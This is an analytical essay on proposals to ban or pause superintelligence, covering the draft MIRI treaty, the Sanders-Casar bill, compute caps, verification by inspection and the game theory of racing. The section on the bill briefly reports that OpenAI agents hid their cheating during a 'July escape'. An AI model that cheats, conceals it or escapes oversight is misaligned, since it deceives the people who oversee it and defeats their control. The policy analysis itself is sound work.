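The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement proposes a prohibition on AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Lifting the prohibition would require both scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, so the public could keep the ban in place even if scientists agreed that the AI was safe.

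The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree. It sets no limit on training and does not explain how countries would verify each other's compliance. This vagueness probably helped it attract signatures, but a government could not enforce it as written.

### A draft international agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers that would put such a prohibition into practice. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, each with a veto over the coalition's decisions. It defines superintelligence as AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the treaty limits computing power rather than abilities. It treats anyone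 who exceeds the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence.

The treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations for a training run is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using it, because the treaty allows existing models to stay in service, but nobody could train it further in a run of more than 10²³ operations.

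The treaty would also require owners to keep any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their full rated speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. At half that speed, which is more realistic, they would take four. But they could pass 10²² operations, the level at which a run needs approval, in one or two weeks. The chip limit would therefore enforce the ban on large runs much better than it would enforce the approval rule for medium-sized ones.

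Scher and colleagues would also forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or the treaty harder to enforce. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think a ban would fail without such limits. Inspectors would let medium-sized training runs use only techniques on an approved list. Safety testing, self-driving cars and medical technology could be exempt.

The halt might last for decades. Before ending it, governments might want researchers to have solved safety problems reliably for years and agreed on methods for controlling superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would sacrifice some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry and give up America's lead. They also accept that governments were not ready to sign it in 2025, so they suggest working up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

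### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill from Sanders and Casar would apply only in the United States. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it that day as "as-yet unnumbered", which suggests that they had not formally introduced it. Formally introducing it now would achieve little because this Congress is about to end.

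A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the safety rules needed to end the bill's pause on advanced AI. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Sanders and Casar compare the maximum penalty of 20 years in prison to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

They also say the bill would hold companies to their own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop developing AI they could not operate safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. It adds that none had taken meaningful steps to honour these promises. That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had announced a pause in some of its training two weeks earlier.

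Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks the present course will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The Democrats' victory in November improved the bill's chances, but Trump would probably veto it.

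### Whether the bill would cover existing models

The definition of superintelligence seems to have changed between the summary that Sanders and Casar released on September 3 and the bill unveiled on September 23. The summary covered AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Roll Call and Fortune reported that the bill covered AI that exceeds human abilities. Both versions also covered AI capable of overthrowing or disempowering humanity.

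The word "match" could well have covered a model already on sale. OpenAI released Astra the day Sanders announced the bill, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. AGI, as usually defined, would closely fit the first summary, so on a strict reading OpenAI could have had to destroy Astra.

"Exceed" is a harder test to meet, but officials would have to decide whether to compare a model with an average person or with the best experts, and on how many tasks. A model might be a better programmer than anyone in the world and still be a worse manager than many people.

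The bill might apply to existing models anyway, because it also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify its own functions. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the July escape, so a prosecutor could argue that they met the test for deception. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. A clear exemption for models already in use would make his claim easier to believe and give people who use them less reason to oppose the bill.

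### A pause on the largest runs, and appeals from other governments

On 18 November, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026). This would be easier to define than a ban on superintelligence, because officials would only need to determine how large a training run is. Companies could keep selling access to existing models and training specialised ones, such as voice models or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. During the pause, they could also make their models more secure and help to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Hendrycks said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years, so he now wanted "a more blunt intervention".

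Other governments have mostly asked for less. Twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared on 21 September that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. The next day, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Hendrix (2026), in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, quotes Sam Altman's warning to the Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI".

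Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, wants every country to halt the development of AI's most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement. He also wants countries to bar companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from their markets. A country with no frontier developer could bar these companies without waiting for the United States or China to act, though it would lose access to the companies' products.

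Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses of AI, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The compact would not ban superintelligence, but disclosure and independent checks resemble the transparency measures that Scher and colleagues would introduce first. AI companies have signed the Paris Call, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. A safety group complained that the initiative "lacks teeth", according to a headline in Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *When The Chips Are Down*.

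### How inspectors would verify a ban

Few governments would stop developing AI without some way to check that their rivals had stopped too. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could do this because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Their system would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers.
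2. They track new chips from the few factories that make them.
3. Owners keep large groups of chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.
4. Before a run above 10²² operations, the developer shows inspectors its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
5. Officials interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers to report forbidden work. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it.

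Existing chips may be the hardest to deal with, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding some. Inspectors would also need physical access at first, since engineers have not yet perfected tamper-resistant devices that report what a chip is doing. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, which China does not recognise as a state. But Taiwan already accepts international inspections of its nuclear facilities without belonging to the main nuclear treaty, and it could accept chip inspections in a similar way.

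Inspections can expose a secret project but cannot stop a country that openly breaks the treaty. Other members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then take stronger action to disrupt its work. Such action would be dangerous against the United States or China.

### How better algorithms weaken a compute cap

Better training methods undermine a fixed compute limit, as Barnett warned. Scher and colleagues assume that methods improve threefold a year, the lowest estimate mentioned earlier. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the improvement at about sixfold. At that rate, a developer could train an equally capable model with 1/36 of the compute after two years.

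The table shows how many operations it would take to match the largest legal training run under a cap of 10²⁴ operations if developers had only the methods available when the cap began.

| Time since the cap began | Methods improve threefold a year | Methods improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 years | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 years | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |

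In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, a developer limited to 10²⁴ operations could match a current run of 10²⁶ after about two years and seven months. At threefold a year, it would take a little over four years.

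Kaplan also said that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed most to recent progress. This is a problem for legislators who set their threshold at 10²⁶, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did. A pause on all runs above that level would have let Anthropic train most of its 2026 models, so Hendrycks's proposal would need a much lower limit to have a substantial effect.

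A strict cap on compute would probably slow improvements in methods, since Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But progress can come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the compute required by a factor of about seven. A cap without limits on research could therefore fail with little warning.

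### Whether a ban needs a surveillance state

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, appeared on the same panel as Hendrycks. He objected that enforcing a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". He also thinks current models already count as AGI.

His objection seems exaggerated as a reply to Hendrycks, at least in the early years. Inspectors would need to watch some very large data centres, and most people would never meet an inspector. The objection is more serious for the MIRI treaty, which covers much smaller groups of chips and would let officials question researchers about their work.

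If governments capped compute but did not restrict research, surveillance would eventually have to spread much further. Better methods would reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the 16-chip limit. If methods became three times more efficient each year, the limit would fall below two chips after two years. With sixfold annual improvements, it would fall below half a chip. Scher and colleagues think monitoring consumer computers would be wrong even if it were possible, which is one of their reasons for restricting research. A lasting ban would therefore require closely monitoring several thousand researchers or, eventually, a huge number of computer owners.

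Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but they expect less tyranny under the treaty than without it. Otherwise, they argue, perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research. This is a reasonable answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is far off or impossible would be accepting more surveillance for very little benefit.

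### When self-interest favours a halt

Critics of a ban often argue that each country does best by racing, whatever its rivals do. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that an American ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after the 2025 statement.

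*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) uses game theory to examine this argument. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement. In the model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Uncontrolled superintelligence means a loss of *C* for both states. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while a state that pauses takes every precaution and may still finish first.

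A simplified example shows how the choice depends on *C*. Suppose the states are equally advanced and the loser gets nothing, so *W* = 1. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, assume that it wins 80% of the time. The average payoffs to a state are then:

- 0.5 if both pause;
- 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) if it races and its rival pauses;
- 0.2 − 0.12*C* if it pauses and its rival races;
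- 0.425 − 0.15*C* if both race.

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.32 | −0.16 | −0.03 | Do the same as the rival |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.52 | −1.00 | −1.08 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

Critics of a ban argue that the states face a prisoner's dilemma, and they are right if a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good. Once *C* exceeds 1.5, a state should pause if it trusts its rival to pause, and inspections become valuable because they can create that trust. If *C* exceeds 7.5, a state should pause even if its rival races.

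Roussel and colleagues also consider the case where one state is well ahead. The leader may be able to pause and still expect to win, while its rival races because it sees a chance to overtake. An American pause could lead China to race in this way if Chinese leaders worried less about losing control of AI.

A smaller advantage for the winner makes a halt easier. If the loser still received half the benefits, the two thresholds in the example would fall from 1.5 and 7.5 to 0.25 and 3.25. A credible promise to share medical and economic gains could therefore partly substitute for inspections.

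The risk of catastrophe matters just as much. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% estimate on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. If the risk were 1%, a state should match its rival's pause only if a catastrophe would be more than 36 times as bad as winning is good. A government might well think human extinction is that bad, but it would also have to take a 1% risk seriously.

Governments act on the danger they perceive, and Trump appears to see much to gain from AI and little risk. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing, citing expert statements and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Public opinion could influence an American president through elections, but polls of Americans are poor evidence of what China's leaders believe.

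The model also fits a temporary pause better than a permanent ban. States that pause can still win the prize later. A permanent ban rules that out, which makes cooperation less rewarding and cheating more tempting.

### How an agreement would end

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, argues that governments will want to know how an agreement ends before they sign it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Finke examined major treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set conditions for ending completely once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set time limits or explained how a dissatisfied member could leave.

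Finke considers several conditions for raising the limit on AI compute. A fixed date is easy to verify but does not show that AI has become safe. A panel of scientists could judge safety more accurately, but governments might disagree with its conclusions. A long period without serious incidents would be weak evidence that more powerful models are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause an incident.

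Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and serious disruption to society. If the member governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to build one.

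This would be easier to sign than MIRI's treaty, but opponents could also outlast it more easily. A company that opposed the limit would need to prevent agreement for only five to seven years, and could meanwhile prepare for a rapid restart, which would add to the compute overhang. Countries also leave treaties that no longer suit them. The United States withdrew from a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

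### Precedents for restraint

Scientists have left some technologies undeveloped for decades. After researchers in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many countries banned cloning human babies, and nobody is known to have cloned one. When a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, China imprisoned him. But human cloning offers little profit and no obvious military advantage, so governments gave up little by banning it.

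Nuclear power is a better example of people giving up something valuable. No reactor ordered by an American utility after 1978 began operating until 2023. Regulation was only one cause of this gap, and other countries kept building reactors. The American experience shows that a promising industry can stall for a generation, but not that a worldwide ban would work.

Arms treaties resemble the AI proposals more closely because they restrict things that rivals want. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and required navies to scrap dozens of them. Warships are hard to hide, and the treaty lasted until Japan withdrew in the 1930s. The Soviet Union could break the Biological Weapons Convention more easily because it could make the weapons in ordinary-looking laboratories.

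Large data centres are about as hard to hide as warships, so inspectors would have a good chance of enforcing a cap on the largest training runs. Research on algorithms is easier to conceal than a biological weapons programme because it can be done on a few computers. A lasting ban would depend on restricting this research, which would be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce.

### Racing towards the system that people fear

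New York was able to revisit its decision about Uber, but governments may not get a second chance with superintelligence. If supporters of a ban are right, the first developer to build it will lose control of it, and no legislature will be able to correct the mistake. If they are wrong, building it quickly would bring great benefits sooner. Racing does not make a safe outcome more likely, and it leaves less time to find out which side is right.

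One reply is that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so it would be better for a careful developer in a democracy to do it. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has given a similar reason for taking part in the race. This is a good reason to compete if the careful developer can control what it builds, but if nobody can, the developer's nationality and intentions will make little difference.

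Racing could also lead to stricter controls than an early ban would require. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. Scher and colleagues expect this to require more invasive measures, particularly if copies have spread. Developers who race to avoid a surveillance state might therefore give governments more reason to create one.

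The case for speed is stronger for AI that falls short of superintelligence. A company could hurry to release tools for medicine or science while supporting a ban on anything beyond human control. Hendrycks would allow specialised models, and Casar wants AI to produce medical breakthroughs. But the general-purpose models that help scientists are also getting better at automating AI research, and developers may not know in advance which model will lead to superintelligence.

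### The record

| | A ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|
| First call for the restriction | October 2025 at the latest, in the Statement on Superintelligence; Yudkowsky had demanded a worldwide halt to large training runs in March 2023 |
| When it became binding | Not yet; no country has enacted a ban, and the MIRI treaty is only a draft |
| What developers built or released in between | Mythos, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, among other models |
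| Whether that changed the outcome | Undecided: the new models increased support for a ban, but some of them might already meet the definition in the bill's first summary |
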